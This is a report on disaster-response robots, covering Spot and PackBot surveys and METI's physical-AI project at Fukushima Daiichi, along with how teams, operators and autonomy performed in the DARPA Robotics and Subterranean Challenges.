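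An operator drives Spot from a safe distance, but walking and opening doors are largely autonomous, and neither requires the robot to understand its mission. The operator only indicates a direction, and Spot works out where to put each foot. To open a door, the operator marks the handle and the hinge side, and Spot does the rest. Boston Dynamics, which sells Spot, says this is 10 to 20 times faster than using a manually operated gripper. Speed matters on a mission with limited battery life.

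PackBot has also stayed in service. From 19 August to 19 September 2025, TEPCO used Spot and PackBot to survey the room around unit 3's personnel airlock, a possible extra route to the debris. TEPCO's *Investigation Results for the inside of the Unit 3 Personal Access Lock* (2025) lists camera inspection, dose measurements and a laser scan.

Spot shows that a robot can be useful at Fukushima without years of custom engineering, if its body fits the site and people steer it. It is much less clear whether Spot could work under a reactor. Boston Dynamics reports that testers exposed it to 82 years' worth of the permitted human dose, and later to three times as much, without it failing. If the permitted dose is the American limit of 50 millisieverts a year, the larger exposure comes to about 12 grays. Spot would receive that in about ten minutes in the most radioactive part of unit 2's containment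 vessel. It may tolerate much more, but the test does not show that.

### METI's project on robots with physical AI

METI's plan for fiscal 2026 includes a new project on robots with "physical AI". The Japanese government and industry use this term for AI that is installed in robots, perceives its surroundings and acts on them autonomously. The ministry's main reasons are that remote work in severe conditions relies heavily on skilled operators, that their skills are hard to pass on, and that there may not be enough of them. Workers also receive radiation doses while preparing the robots. The project aims to find out whether robots can stand in for both the operators and the workers who prepare the robots.

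The project will attempt one kind of mission, which a four-legged or similar robot should complete without a driver. The robot should walk from the entrance of a reactor building to a highly radioactive area on the first floor, such as the one around the control rods' hydraulic units, measure radiation and carry out other checks there, and then walk back.

The developers plan to build a virtual copy of the floor from laser scans, train an AI model in it by repeated practice, and then transfer the model to a real robot. METI expects the requirements, the virtual floor and the first trained functions in fiscal 2026. Prototypes should follow in fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028, with tests in mock-ups and similar facilities. The promised results end with a list of remaining difficulties and do not yet include a working robot in the reactor building.

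Kufusha, a robotics start-up, won the project together with JAEA, a University of Tokyo laboratory and three other companies. According to Kufusha's *過酷環境下の遠隔作業におけるフィジカルAIを搭載したロボット活用技術の開発を開始* (2026), JAEA contributes its test facilities and its knowledge of the site. One partner will build the simulation with a game engine, and another has software that turns laser scans into three-dimensional models. A third will clean up noisy scan data and make the system's data processing auditable.

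By this report's definitions, METI has asked for a narrow system. The building, floor, starting point and type of job are all fixed, and the robot is trained in a copy of that floor. To survey a different building, the developers would probably have to scan it and retrain the robot, though that might be much faster than writing a new program. The robot would complete a mission by itself, and might choose its own path and decide how to get round an obstacle, but people would still decide the mission's purpose and scope.

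The software could turn out to be more general than the task. Kufusha works with vision-language-action models, reinforcement learning (in which a controller improves by trial and error) and imitation of human demonstrations, and does not commit the project to any one of them. If the project used a vision-language-action model, a general-purpose model would be operating in a reactor building, though not a general-purpose agent. METI also hopes that other industries can use the results, which gives the developers some reason not to train a robot for only one corridor.

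The method requires a scan of the site before training can begin, which limits its use outside Fukushima. That requirement is reasonable for a building that robots have been entering since 2011, but nobody will have scanned a building that collapsed an hour ago. A robot trained on many different simulated buildings might cope with an unfamiliar one, but METI's project is not designed to test that.

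### A consortium, and 400 billion yen with no breakdown

Ida (2026) reported in *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Nikkei Asia, August 2026) that the Japanese government and TEPCO would launch a consortium on using AI robots and drones in the cleanup. Hong (2026) summarises Nikkei's reporting in more detail in *日후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 ‘AI 로봇’ 투입*. The government and TEPCO planned to set up the group by the end of 2026, probably with AI start-ups, manufacturers and universities as members, to exchange views on how physical AI could help. Possible projects include drones that survey the buildings, robots that collect data, and arms that cut up and remove pipes.

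These are mostly preparatory jobs. Before TEPCO can install equipment for retrieving debris, it has to inspect the buildings and clear obstacles from places too radioactive for people. Each candidate machine could be a narrow system, with no need to plan the decommissioning. The drones would need to fly without hitting anything, and the arms would need to recognise and cut pipes.

According to the same reporting, METI intends to budget about 400 billion yen. Hong calls this only a "related" budget and does not say how it would be divided. It more likely covers METI's wider spending on physical AI, including a national foundation model for robots, than AI robots for Fukushima alone, because the sum is very large for a group whose first task is to exchange views. How much of it, if any, would go to the plant is unknown.

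### Why full-scale retrieval slipped to 2037

TEPCO had aimed to begin full-scale retrieval at unit 3 in the early 2030s. In July 2025 it concluded that preparation alone would take 12 to 15 years, so retrieval will start in 2037 at the earliest. Toyoshi Fuketa, who heads decommissioning work at the state-backed body that oversees the clean-up, told reporters that "the difficulty of retrieving the first handful of debris has become apparent", according to World Nuclear News.

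One possible explanation for the slow progress is that the machines are too specialized. The arm entered the reactor nine years after the research began, and it serves one hatch in one unit. Each new opening seems to require another probe, mock-up and round of training. Spot, which was not designed for Fukushima, was surveying rooms there four years before the arm went in. A robot that could adapt to a new task in days might let TEPCO learn in a year what has taken it a decade.

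Some of the arm's delay fits this explanation. Planning and checking its movements in mock-ups took many months, and AI that could plan them from a three-dimensional model might have saved a good part of that time. TEPCO would still have wanted to rehearse with the real arm, because the gap was only one or two centimetres and getting stuck would have had serious consequences. Better planning software would not have supplied the missing spare cameras or released the brake.

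Full-scale retrieval depends even less on how quickly engineers can develop a robot. One of TEPCO's two plans for unit 3 involves demolishing a radioactive waste building next door. METI lists other work that must be done before or during retrieval: removing highly radioactive pipes, containing the dust from cutting, measuring how much fuel is in each piece, and storing debris that gives off hydrogen. In January 2026, TEPCO (2026) was still checking the assumptions behind its preparations for unit 3.

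Full removal also involves far larger amounts than sampling. METI's *Overview of progress on Decommissioning and Fukushima reconstruction* (2025) keeps the target of finishing decommissioning between 2041 and 2051. To remove 880 tonnes between 2037 and 2051, TEPCO would have to average more than 60 tonnes a year, or about 170 kilograms a day. The present arm can carry 10 kilograms, according to Asama, and will probably bring out a few grams. TEPCO needs heavy equipment, openings large enough for it, and somewhere to put the removed debris, because faster sampling would not close that gap.

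Waste storage is already a constraint at unit 1, where rubble from the 2011 explosion still covers the upper floors. TEPCO has to clear the rubble before it can remove 392 spent fuel assemblies from a pool there. Suzuki (2026) reports in *Fukushima nuke plant struggles to clear radioactive waste debris* that the company must build new storage to keep up with the waste. Money could become another constraint. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima* that Japan's Board of Audit has warned that the decommissioning may cost considerably more than planned.

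The physical conditions and the lack of information therefore explain the 2037 date better than the robots' specialization does. But robots have to collect that information, so slow robot development still delays the work. TEPCO found the hole under unit 3's reactor fifteen years after the accident. If a drone had found it in 2020, engineers could have started planning around it six years earlier. More adaptable survey robots could make such discoveries sooner, which is probably how METI's project could help most, but they would have to be small enough to get in and tough enough to keep working inside.

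## The DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2012 to 2015

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, which Gill Pratt ran in response to the Fukushima accident, dealt with disasters that nobody has prepared for, where a robot must use whatever doors, tools and vehicles it finds. Engineers at Fukushima, by contrast, can spend years fitting a machine to a single hatch. DARPA wanted robots that had task-level autonomy under human supervision and that people with little or no robotics training could operate.

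### Eight tasks, one hour and a bad connection

The contest had three rounds. In June 2013, teams guided a simulated robot through three tasks. In December 2013, 16 teams took real robots to a Florida speedway for the Trials, which had eight separate tasks worth up to four points each. The robots could use power cords, wired communications and safety lines that would catch them if they fell. SCHAFT, a Tokyo company that Google had recently bought, won with 27 points out of 32. It later withdrew from the contest to work on a commercial product.

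The Finals took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015, with 23 teams. DARPA took away the cords and safety lines and gave each robot one hour to do eight tasks in a row:

1. Drive a utility vehicle along a course.
2. Get out of the vehicle.
3. Open a door and go through it.
4. Turn a valve through a full circle.
5. Cut a marked circle out of a wall with a power drill.
6. Do a surprise task, which was to push down a lever on one day and to move a plug to another socket on the other.
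7. Cross either a field of debris or a stretch of tilted cinder blocks.
8. Climb a flight of stairs.

Each task was worth one point. Teams had one run a day, the better run counted, and time broke ties. DARPA had announced in 2014 that nobody could help a robot that fell or got stuck, but at the Finals teams could reset their robots and continue.

Pratt called the poor communication between people and robots the most important aspect of the contest, according to Robohub's *DARPA's Robotics Challenge a pocket sized guide to the finals*. IWL, which supplied the equipment, describes the set-up in *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*. The operators sat about a quarter of a mile from the course. A slow link of 9,600 bits per second carried their commands and basic readings, and was meant to stay open throughout. A fast link of 300 megabits per second carried camera images and laser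 scans from the robot. The fast link ran continuously while the robot was outdoors, but once the robot went through the door, the link opened for only one second at a time, between blackouts of up to 30 seconds.

Some teams limited each complete picture of the scene to what they could send in a third of a second, so that at least one would fit into each gap between blackouts. At full speed, they could send 100 megabits in that time, which would have taken almost three hours over the slow link. While the robot was inside the building, operators therefore had to work largely from snapshots up to half a minute old. The blackouts became shorter during a run and stopped after 45 minutes, so slow teams had a better connection towards the end.

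Three teams completed all eight tasks. The table shows the top seven, with their scores from the Trials for comparison.

| Team | Robot | Trials, out of 32 | Finals, out of 8 | Time in the Finals (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST (South Korea) | DRC-Hubo | 8 | 8 | 44:28 |
| IHMC Robotics (US) | Running Man, an Atlas | 20 | 8 | 50:26 |
| Tartan Rescue (US) | CHIMP | 18 | 8 | 55:15 |
| NimbRo Rescue (Germany) | Momaro | – | 7 | 34:00 |
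| RoboSimian (US) | RoboSimian | 14 | 7 | 47:59 |
| MIT (US) | Helios, an Atlas | 16 | 7 | 50:25 |
| WPI-CMU (US) | WARNER, an Atlas | 11 | 7 | 56:06 |

KAIST won 2 million dollars. NimbRo's robot, Momaro, did not climb the stairs, which makes its time less remarkable than it looks. Four teams scored nothing. Even so, the field had improved a good deal in the 18 months between the Trials and the Finals. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* reports that only four teams scored points for driving at the Trials, whereas 18 attempted the drive at the Finals.

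Atlas is a humanoid robot built by Boston Dynamics. Several teams used it and could change little of its hardware, so differences between these teams came largely from their software and operators.

### How a robot turned the valve

Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *No Falls, No Resets*, describe how their own team, WPI-CMU, turned the valve. The team came from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, and its method was fairly typical:

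1. The operator sends the robot to the valve. Software plans the footsteps and keeps the robot balanced, and the operator can correct a footstep that looks wrong.
2. The operator draws a line on the valve with a mouse, in one of the camera images.
3. Software uses the line to separate the valve from its background and calculate its position.
4. The robot carries out a prepared plan, adjusted to that position. It puts its fingers inside the handwheel and turns it, whereas some other teams' robots gripped the rim.
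5. The operator watches, and steps in if something goes wrong. That can mean marking a new target, moving the hand in a chosen direction, or setting individual joints.

The robot turned the valve in both of its runs, and the team considered valve turning one of its most reliable tasks. NimbRo's operators did more of the work, because one of them had to set the valve's position and orientation by hand.

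For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the other teams' own accounts and watched videos of the runs to find out how much autonomy those teams had used. They found that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, even within a single task. People usually located the objects, and software handled balance and walking. If everything went to plan, the operator typically only had to point out the object.

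The plans were specialised for tasks the teams already knew, so this was further from what DARPA wanted than it sounds. The valve's position and size could vary but not its type, because DARPA had told the teams what to expect and most of them did not program for anything else. Most robots had one plan for each task, although CHIMP had a much richer library. Atkeson and colleagues describe the most that anyone could have expected, which no robot achieved: an operator tells the robot to turn valve 204, and the robot finds the valve on a map, picks a suitable plan from a library covering many types of valve, and adapts it.

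The surprise task was the only one teams could not fully plan in advance, though they knew roughly what kind of task it would be. WPI-CMU's operators did it by controlling the robot directly and commanding simple hand grasps. They supplied the plan that the software lacked, much as the PackBot crews had in 2011.

The teams also altered the equipment to suit their robots. Atlas was too big for the driver's seat, so it drove from the passenger side. According to the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), the institute's team, IHMC, clamped a handle to the steering wheel, built a hydraulic accelerator pedal for the passenger side, and added a step so the robot could get out. It also stuck a checkerboard pattern on the bonnet so the robot could work out its position in the car. A human-like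 shape is supposed to let a robot use equipment made for people, but it only partly did so in the driving task. A vehicle abandoned at a disaster site would have none of these modifications.

### Operator errors, fragile behaviours and broken forearms

Each of the top six teams had at least one major operator error, which led to a fall, a failed task, or a reset or long delay. IHMC's errors were ordinary oversights. At the Trials, its Atlas robot squatted to turn the valves, with its knees at the limit of their strength. The operators forgot to make it stand up before walking, so a knee gave way and it fell. On the first day of the Finals, the robot had to step down from a high cinder block onto a tilted one. Atlas's ankles do not bend far enough for such a step unless the operator changes several settings first. The team did not realise this step required those changes, and the robot fell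 backwards.

Behaviours also failed because of small differences between practice and the contest. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. AIST-NEDO's robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell as it came off the rough terrain. CHIMP had problems with changes in friction. WPI-CMU had to adjust settings that had been stable throughout its tests, possibly because the robot was running on a battery for the first time. In an earlier DARPA project, Atkeson and colleagues had seen behaviours that worked perfectly in their laboratory become erratic on a supposedly identical course.

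IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU had all practised the tasks on replicas of the course, but software bugs still caused falls or other problems for all three at the Finals. One bug contributed to IHMC's second fall, on the stairs. The team was also rushing because it had little time left, and it suspected that the first fall had left the robot swaying.

The hardware was unreliable too, although Pratt told Communications of the ACM that the top half of the teams had almost no hardware breakdowns at the Trials. By the Finals, Atlas had new electric forearms, and IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU had to replace faulty ones during the event. WPI-CMU's robot typically ran for hours, or at most days, before something broke.

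Even a fairly reliable robot will often fail when it has to complete eight tasks in a row. In practice, IHMC succeeded at each task in more than four out of five attempts. If each task succeeded exactly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all eight only about 17 per cent of the time. An even chance would require a success rate of about 92 per cent on each task. A robot can therefore do well in videos of single tasks and still be unlikely to finish a mission.

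### WPI-CMU's automatic stop

WPI-CMU scored 14 of the 16 points available over the two days, seven in each run. It was the only team that attempted every task without a fall or a reset. Its robot was deliberately slow, taking one 40-centimetre step every four seconds although it could walk four times as fast. The robot also had software that stopped it when it was about to fall.

The software tracks how far the robot is from tipping. Engineers use a quantity called the capture point, which is roughly the spot where a moving robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. If the spot lies well within the area covered by its feet, the robot can stop without taking a step. WPI-CMU added a term for forces from outside:

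corrected capture point = x + v√(z/g) + Δ

Here x is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, v its horizontal speed, z its height, and g the acceleration due to gravity. Δ is the shift caused by an outside force, plus any error in the robot's model of its own weight. For a force F on a robot of mass m, the shift is Fz/(mg).

If a 150-kilogram robot with its centre of mass a metre above the ground leans on a drill, and the wall pushes back with 150 newtons, the force moves the corrected capture point about ten centimetres backwards. Drifting backwards at ten centimetres a second would add only about three centimetres. So a robot that is barely moving can be close to falling, and software that tracked only its position and speed would miss most of the danger.

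While the robot uses its arms, the software continuously estimates these forces. If the corrected capture point leaves a safe region inside the robot's footprint, the software cancels the arm movements and freezes the robot in its current pose, while the balance controller keeps running. An operator then works out what happened and moves the robot to a safe position.

The stop prevented two falls at the Finals. In one, the right forearm failed as the robot began to cut the wall. The loose forearm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the robot, and the operator recovered it. In the rehearsal, related software had halted the robot when its head cage caught on the door frame. Human attention still mattered. On the first day, the operators themselves noticed that a foot had landed across two cinder blocks, stopped the robot and found a way to continue.

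The automatic stop is a narrow function that protects against many different problems. It uses no information about drills or door frames, yet it worked for a mechanical failure that nobody had programmed it to recognise. But it can only stop the robot, so an operator still has to decide what to do next. The team also switched it off while the robot was getting out of the car. That task was complex, and the robot's position relative to the car was hard to estimate, so the team had trouble finding reliable ways for the robot to recover.

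Atkeson and colleagues argued that robots are useless for disaster recovery if people have to rescue them. Among the teams that attempted all the tasks, they thought only their own robot and CHIMP would have been useful, or perhaps even survived, if nobody could have gone in to help. They were competitors, and this standard favours their team, but it is a fair one for hazardous work. The official ranking did not use it, and IHMC came second despite needing a reset on the first day. Atkeson and colleagues added that none of the robots could have coped with a site as difficult as Fukushima Daiichi.

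### What researchers learned from watching the operators

Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) studied the operators more systematically in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. They observed all 23 robots on the course, and 20 of the teams also let them watch from the control room. They recorded how each team controlled its robot, divided the work, and combined data from different sensors. They then split each task into subtasks by the complexity of the movements, and compared the teams' methods with their number of attempts, times and critical incidents.

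Teams tended to do better if they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's and merged data from several sensors into views that the operator could see from different angles. IHMC discovered the need for such views while preparing for the Trials, because Atlas could not turn its head, which made doors and debris hard to judge. The team combined images from the head camera and two wide-angle chest cameras into a single picture that the operator could look around in. The operator could also lay a virtual door over the real one in the camera image and click on it to send the robot through.

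The study found correlations among a small number of teams. A team with a good interface may also have had a better robot or more time to practise, so it is hard to tell how much the interface contributed. Boston Engineering's *Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) Guidelines and Best Practices*, based on the evaluation of the teams, recommends having as few operators as possible. NimbRo was an exception. According to The Robot Report, the team came fourth with nine people controlling Momaro during different tasks, one of them with a virtual-reality headset.

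IHMC had one person controlling the robot and three others advising. Two planned the run, and a co-pilot read out a checklist based on mistakes from practice. The team collected data on the arrangement and concluded that a co-pilot could prevent many failures. This conclusion fits the errors the team had made, since a checklist could easily include a reminder to have the robot stand up before walking.

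### More general software, or better interfaces and hardware?

People have drawn two opposing lessons from the contest. One is that software written for known tasks breaks when anything changes, so disaster robots need more general software. The other is that the most cost-effective way to improve the robots was to help their operators and fix their hardware. Atkeson and colleagues, who had entered the contest thinking that the robots were the problem, concluded that the operators were, and called human-robot interaction the most cost-effective area for research.

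The longer drill bit and the four-centimetre error support the case for more general software only in the sense that the robots needed to tolerate more variation within their existing tasks. They did not need to take on new tasks or choose their own goals. The more general planning tools of 2015 also performed poorly. WPI-CMU used TrajOpt, which could plan a movement for any task from the shapes of the robot and its surroundings, but it was slow and often produced unusable movements, so an operator had to check each one. The team later concluded that it should have prepared every movement in advance and adjusted it to the target. Planning tools have changed a great deal since, so these results are weak evidence of what general software could do now.

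The drill task is a better argument for generality. WPI-CMU and MIT both planned to pick up the drill with two hands, and each was unable to do the task on a day when its robot had a broken forearm. Other teams had their robots use the shelf in place of a second hand. Software able to generate that solution on the spot might have earned the point, and this ability is close to what a general-purpose agent is supposed to offer. A one-handed backup plan would also have worked, and the forearms failed often enough that the need for one was foreseeable.

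The best evidence for the other lesson is IHMC's two runs, made a day apart with the same robot on the same course. In the first, the robot fell twice and scored seven points. The team then had it repaired, fixed the bug, revised its stair procedure, went more slowly and scored eight. None of these changes made the software more general. This is only one pair of runs, and luck may have helped, but few other comparisons at the Finals hold so much constant. KAIST's rise from eight points at the Trials to first place also suggests that hardware mattered. Its robot, DRC-Hubo, could roll on wheels as well as walk, which suited the flat parts of the course, and the team had worked hard on keeping the motors cool.

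The amount of autonomy does not explain the ranking well. MIT, which designed its robot to be very autonomous, scored seven points, the same as NimbRo, which used nine operators. Atkeson and colleagues found that the teams used autonomy in surprisingly similar ways, although some Japanese newspapers blamed a lack of it for their country's poor results. IWL observed that the more successful robots tended to send the least data, but its inference that they were more autonomous is doubtful. In the simulated round of 2013, IHMC had found that it could use little data with minimal robot autonomy if its interface showed operators only what they needed.

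Better interfaces and more autonomy can also go together. WPI-CMU's operators could steer the car despite the delay but found it hard to control its speed by telling the robot how far to press the pedal, so the team had software hold the speed that the operator chose. The team credits this and a better display for its successful driving on both days. Operators make fewer mistakes when they have less to do, and narrow automation can be the easiest way to reduce their workload.

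The lesson about interfaces and hardware explains more of what happened in 2015. But "most cost-effective" was a judgement by experienced participants, and nobody had costed the alternatives. That judgement also depends on known tasks, a link to the robot, and operators who had practised for months, all of which the contest guaranteed.

### Which limits remained in 2026

Walking has improved the most. In 2015, operators often had to check and correct individual footsteps, and no walking humanoid that fell got up again, although CHIMP, which rolled on tracks, did. Spot now places its own feet, and its 2025 survey at Fukushima shows that a legged robot can do useful work at a real nuclear site. But the survey took place in a building with solid floors, so it does not show that Spot could cross a collapsed building. Loose rubble is harder because, as Atkeson and colleagues point out, a robot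 has to press down on it to make a foothold before putting its full weight there.

Robots now open doors faster, but Spot's operator still has to mark the door first, just as WPI-CMU's operator marked the valve with a line before the robot turned it.

Preparing a robot for a new task also takes less time now. A software editor by Duncan Calvert, IHMC's co-pilot in 2015, lets an expert program a humanoid for a new type of door in under two hours. This makes specialised plans much less of a handicap when an expert is available. METI's worry about a shortage of skilled operators at Fukushima suggests that DARPA's hope of letting untrained people operate the robots is further off.

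Robots also still need rescuing often enough that contest organisers plan for it. In the research contest RoboCupRescue, the rules in RoboCupRescue (2025) let a team carry its robot back and restart it, but the team loses two minutes. The rules in RoboCupRescue (2026) give extra points for autonomous movement and allow enough time to repeat a task many times, so that the score reflects reliability. These rules have to suit research prototypes, so they are weak evidence about the best commercial machines.

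The Finals also did not settle what a robot should do if it loses contact entirely, because DARPA had promised to keep the slow link open. The link failed anyway on the second day. WPI-CMU's robot lost contact for at least six minutes in front of the stairs while the clock kept running. CHIMP apparently lost contact during several tasks, including the drive, and crashed its car. Neither robot had instructions for a total loss of contact, but Atkeson and colleagues thought that CHIMP could easily have stopped the car by itself, or even driven the whole course, and that their own WPI-CMU robot could have started its next behaviour without being told.

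## The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, 2018 to 2021: exploring without a link to the operator

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ran from 2018 to 2021, the robots had no communication link except what they could set up themselves. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a complete loss of the link had been an accident. The Subterranean Challenge simulated a collapsed mine, an earthquake or people lost in a cave, where rescuers want to know what is inside before they go in. Tranzatto, Miki and colleagues (2022) put the cost of the contest at 82 million dollars in *CERBERUS in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*.

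### Forty objects, one hour and one supervisor

DARPA held one round in a research coal mine in Pittsburgh in August 2019 and another in an unused nuclear power plant in Washington State in February 2020. DARPA cancelled a third round, planned for caves, because of the pandemic. The final took place in September 2021 in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, on a course with tunnel, urban and cave sections.

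In the deciding run, each of eight teams had an hour to find 40 objects. There were ten kinds: mannequins representing survivors, phones, backpacks, drills, fire extinguishers, helmets, ropes, vents, gas-filled rooms and a glowing cube. A team earned a point for each report that gave the right kind of object and a location within five metres of its true position. Each team could send only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing. The teams knew the ten kinds in advance and could collect pictures of them for training, but they did not know the course, which DARPA rearranged after each practice run. The course had smoke, stairs, rails, very narrow passages and openings that closed behind a passing robot.

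Only one person, the supervisor, could communicate with the robots once they were inside. Teleoperation was a poor option because one person can steer only one robot at a time, and rock and concrete block the video needed to drive it. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team called Coordinated Robotics tried it in 2020, with four months to prepare. The supervisor drove a robot in until the video began to fail, moved it back into range to act as a radio relay, and then drove the next robot past it, so each further stretch of tunnel required another robot. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022), Coordinated Robotics still drove by hand through some narrow places in the final. It scored two points, though its lack of DARPA funding was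 also a handicap.

| Team | Main robots | Points, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | Legged and flying, with a wheeled relay | 23 |
| CSIRO Data61 | Tracked, legged and flying | 23 |
| MARBLE | Legged and wheeled | 18 |
| Explorer | Wheeled and flying | 17 |
| CoSTAR | Legged, wheeled and flying | 13 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | Legged, tracked and flying | 7 |
| Coordinated Robotics | Wheeled and flying | 2 |
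| Robotika | Wheeled | 2 |

CERBERUS, a partnership of universities and companies from Europe and the United States, won $2 million on a tie-break against CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency. CERBERUS had reported its last object with more than a minute left, and CSIRO Data61 with 25 seconds left.

### How the robots explored, part by part

CERBERUS relied mainly on four ANYmal robots, which walk on four legs. CSIRO used two tracked robots and two Spots. Both teams' software was all narrow, because each part did one bounded job, but some parts could cope with far more varied surroundings than others.

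The robots' first job was to map their surroundings. Satellite positioning does not work underground, so a robot has to work out its position on a map while building it. CERBERUS's software made a rough estimate of the robot's movement from cameras and motion sensors, improved it by comparing successive laser scans, and then fitted the scans to the map. It checked each estimate before using it and fell back on a simpler one if the check failed. CSIRO's robots used laser scanners and motion sensors, and exchanged pieces of map whenever they were in contact, so that each could build a map of what the whole team had seen. By DARPA's measure, 0 per cent of the points on CSIRO's final map were more than a metre out of place. This software could only make maps, but it did not need a description of the place beforehand. Plain surfaces were harder to map, and the software that merged CERBERUS's maps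 had trouble with a long white corridor. The supervisor went back to relying mostly on the robots' individual maps.

CERBERUS's planner then chose where the robot should go. It scattered possible positions through the free space around the robot, joined them into a network, and found the shortest route to each. It then picked the route from which the sensors should see the most unmapped space. If there was nothing new nearby, it sent the robot to an unexplored edge it had stored earlier. It also turned the robot back when the battery had just enough charge left for the trip home.

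CSIRO's robots divided the unexplored edges among themselves by a kind of auction. Each robot bid for the tasks that would add most to the team's total reward:

S = Σ c·λ^τ

Here c is the reward for a task, τ is the robot's estimated finishing time, and λ is a number below 1 that makes later results worth less. If λ were 0.9 per minute, an edge two minutes away would keep 81 per cent of its value, and one ten minutes away about 35 per cent. The team had tried giving larger rewards for edges with more unseen space behind them, but the robots then passed over small doorways and tunnels in favour of open areas, so it gave every edge the same reward. Neither team's planner could recognise a doorway as something that might lead to more rooms. Each could only direct robots to see more space, although it could do so in a mine, a station or a cave.

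A separate planner worked out a safe path over the ground. CERBERUS's version looked for positions in which the robot's body touched nothing and every leg could reach the floor. A neural network with only 120 parameters, trained on 20 hand-labelled maps, judged which spots could hold a foot. CSIRO's tracked robots were 78 centimetres wide and had to fit through 80-centimetre doors. The team first trained a neural controller for such gaps, which succeeded in 93 per cent of simulated attempts and 73 per cent of real ones. It expected the controller to do badly in places unlike its training, so it used a hand-programmed planner instead. The tunnels were much narrower than expected, and the tracked robots used this planner for about a fifth of the time they spent following paths. Nobody ran the neural controller on the course, so the team's doubts about it remain untested.

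CERBERUS's walking controller shows that a narrow neural network can work in a place it was not trained on. The team trained it entirely in simulation, by trial and error on randomly generated ground, while varying the robot's weight, the slipperiness of the floor and the forces pushing on it. They also corrupted the terrain data so that the network learned to ignore its map of the ground when the map was unreliable. The controller could only walk and tilt the body to drop a radio relay, but it handled every section of the course, and none of the four ANYmals fell. At least one of CSIRO's Spots, which used Boston Dynamics' walking software, fell in each of the team's three runs. The comparison somewhat favors CERBERUS, because its cautious settings kept an ANYmal off a staircase, while a Spot climbed stairs out of contact with its supervisor.

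Object detection was the narrowest part. CERBERUS trained its detector on 40,007 labelled images and used separate sensors to pick up gas and the Bluetooth signals of the phones and the cube. To search for an eleventh kind of object, such as a stretcher, the team would have had to collect new images and train the detector further. Even for the known kinds, a person had to check the detections. CSIRO's robots sent their supervisor 203 reports during the deciding run, and 174 were false.

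Finally, the robots extended the radio network by dropping small relays as they went. On both teams, the supervisor chose where to drop them. CSIRO had written software to place relays automatically but did not use it because a relay in the wrong spot could block a narrow tunnel. CERBERUS laid only three of its eight relays, partly because the supervisor was too busy.

### What the robots did out of contact

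By default, an ANYmal that lost contact walked back along its own path until the link returned. The supervisor could instead give it a time budget, which ranged from 5 to 13 minutes in the deciding run, to explore by itself before returning with its results. Under another rule, the robot retraced its steps if it stopped making progress. These rules were hand-written, and similar ones might have saved the first Quince at Fukushima.

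CSIRO's robots also carried data for one another. When two robots came within range, they exchanged maps and detections, and whichever reached the base first delivered both sets. One of the Spots fell about 40 minutes into the run, out of communication range of the base. A tracked robot later came close enough to collect the Spot's data, which earned the team its last point.

### What the supervisors did

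CERBERUS's supervisor decided which section each ANYmal should explore and drove the wheeled relay into position. Most of the supervisor's remaining work was checking the robots' reports. One robot sent 30 reports of gas in five minutes because the team had set its alarm at half the concentration that DARPA specified. Partly because these reports piled up, the team scored nothing between the 15th and 33rd minutes. The supervisor spent the last seven minutes choosing which reports to submit and gave the robots no new exploration goals.

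Human supervisors also earned points for their teams by recognizing objects. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* reports that the supervisor spotted one object in a video stream and corrected the software's label for two others, so three of the team's 23 points depended on a person identifying what the camera showed. The share was larger for MARBLE, which earned seven of its 18 points from camera images that the supervisor looked at, according to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023).

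CSIRO's supervisor gave more direction. In both practice runs, a Spot had fallen on the same railway tracks. The robots could not learn from those falls by themselves. For the deciding run, the supervisor marked the way to the tracks as low priority, and the first Spot sent into that section explored elsewhere. The two Spots spent most of the run on tasks that the supervisor had assigned or prioritised, but they found their own way and were under joystick control for less than 2 per cent of the time. The last working robot, a tracked one, needed much more help. It followed waypoints for 54 per cent of its run and was under joystick control for another 17 per cent.

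Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, measured how much this direction helped. They ran CSIRO's system on a test course in Brisbane in six pairs of half-hour missions. An expert operator could direct the robots in one mission of each pair but could only confirm detections in the other. The directed robots found 90 of 96 objects and the undirected ones found 81. Much of the difference came from one pair, in which a narrow gap left by an obstacle held up the undirected robots, and they found seven objects while the directed robots found 14.

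So the operator added fairly little when things went well and a great deal when the robots got stuck. The results probably overstate the robots' abilities, though, because the researchers had placed the radio relays beforehand, the site was CSIRO's own, and only two operators took part, both with about 100 runs' experience.

Operators could also do harm by intervening. Kottege and colleagues found that most of their tracked robots' rollovers during cave tests happened when an operator overrode a robot's software to send it somewhere the software had ruled out. The operator had a delayed and partial view of the ground, and so assessed it less reliably than the robot's planner did.

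### Which objects and robots the winners lost

CSIRO missed 17 objects. Its robots never came near nine of them and passed three without detecting them. They detected the other five, but the report of one reached the base too late, and the signals from the other four, which were phones or gas sources, were too imprecise to locate them. Better object recognition would therefore have helped less than getting robots to more of the course.

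The robots kept breaking down or getting trapped, which stopped them from getting further. One Spot fell in the cave section after 22 minutes. A tracked robot turned across a mine rail after 28 minutes and lost a track. An opening then closed behind it, and the damaged robot blocked the only other route, so the remaining tracked robot could not bring a drone through to a large cavern. After the second Spot fell, only one of the four ground robots was still working.

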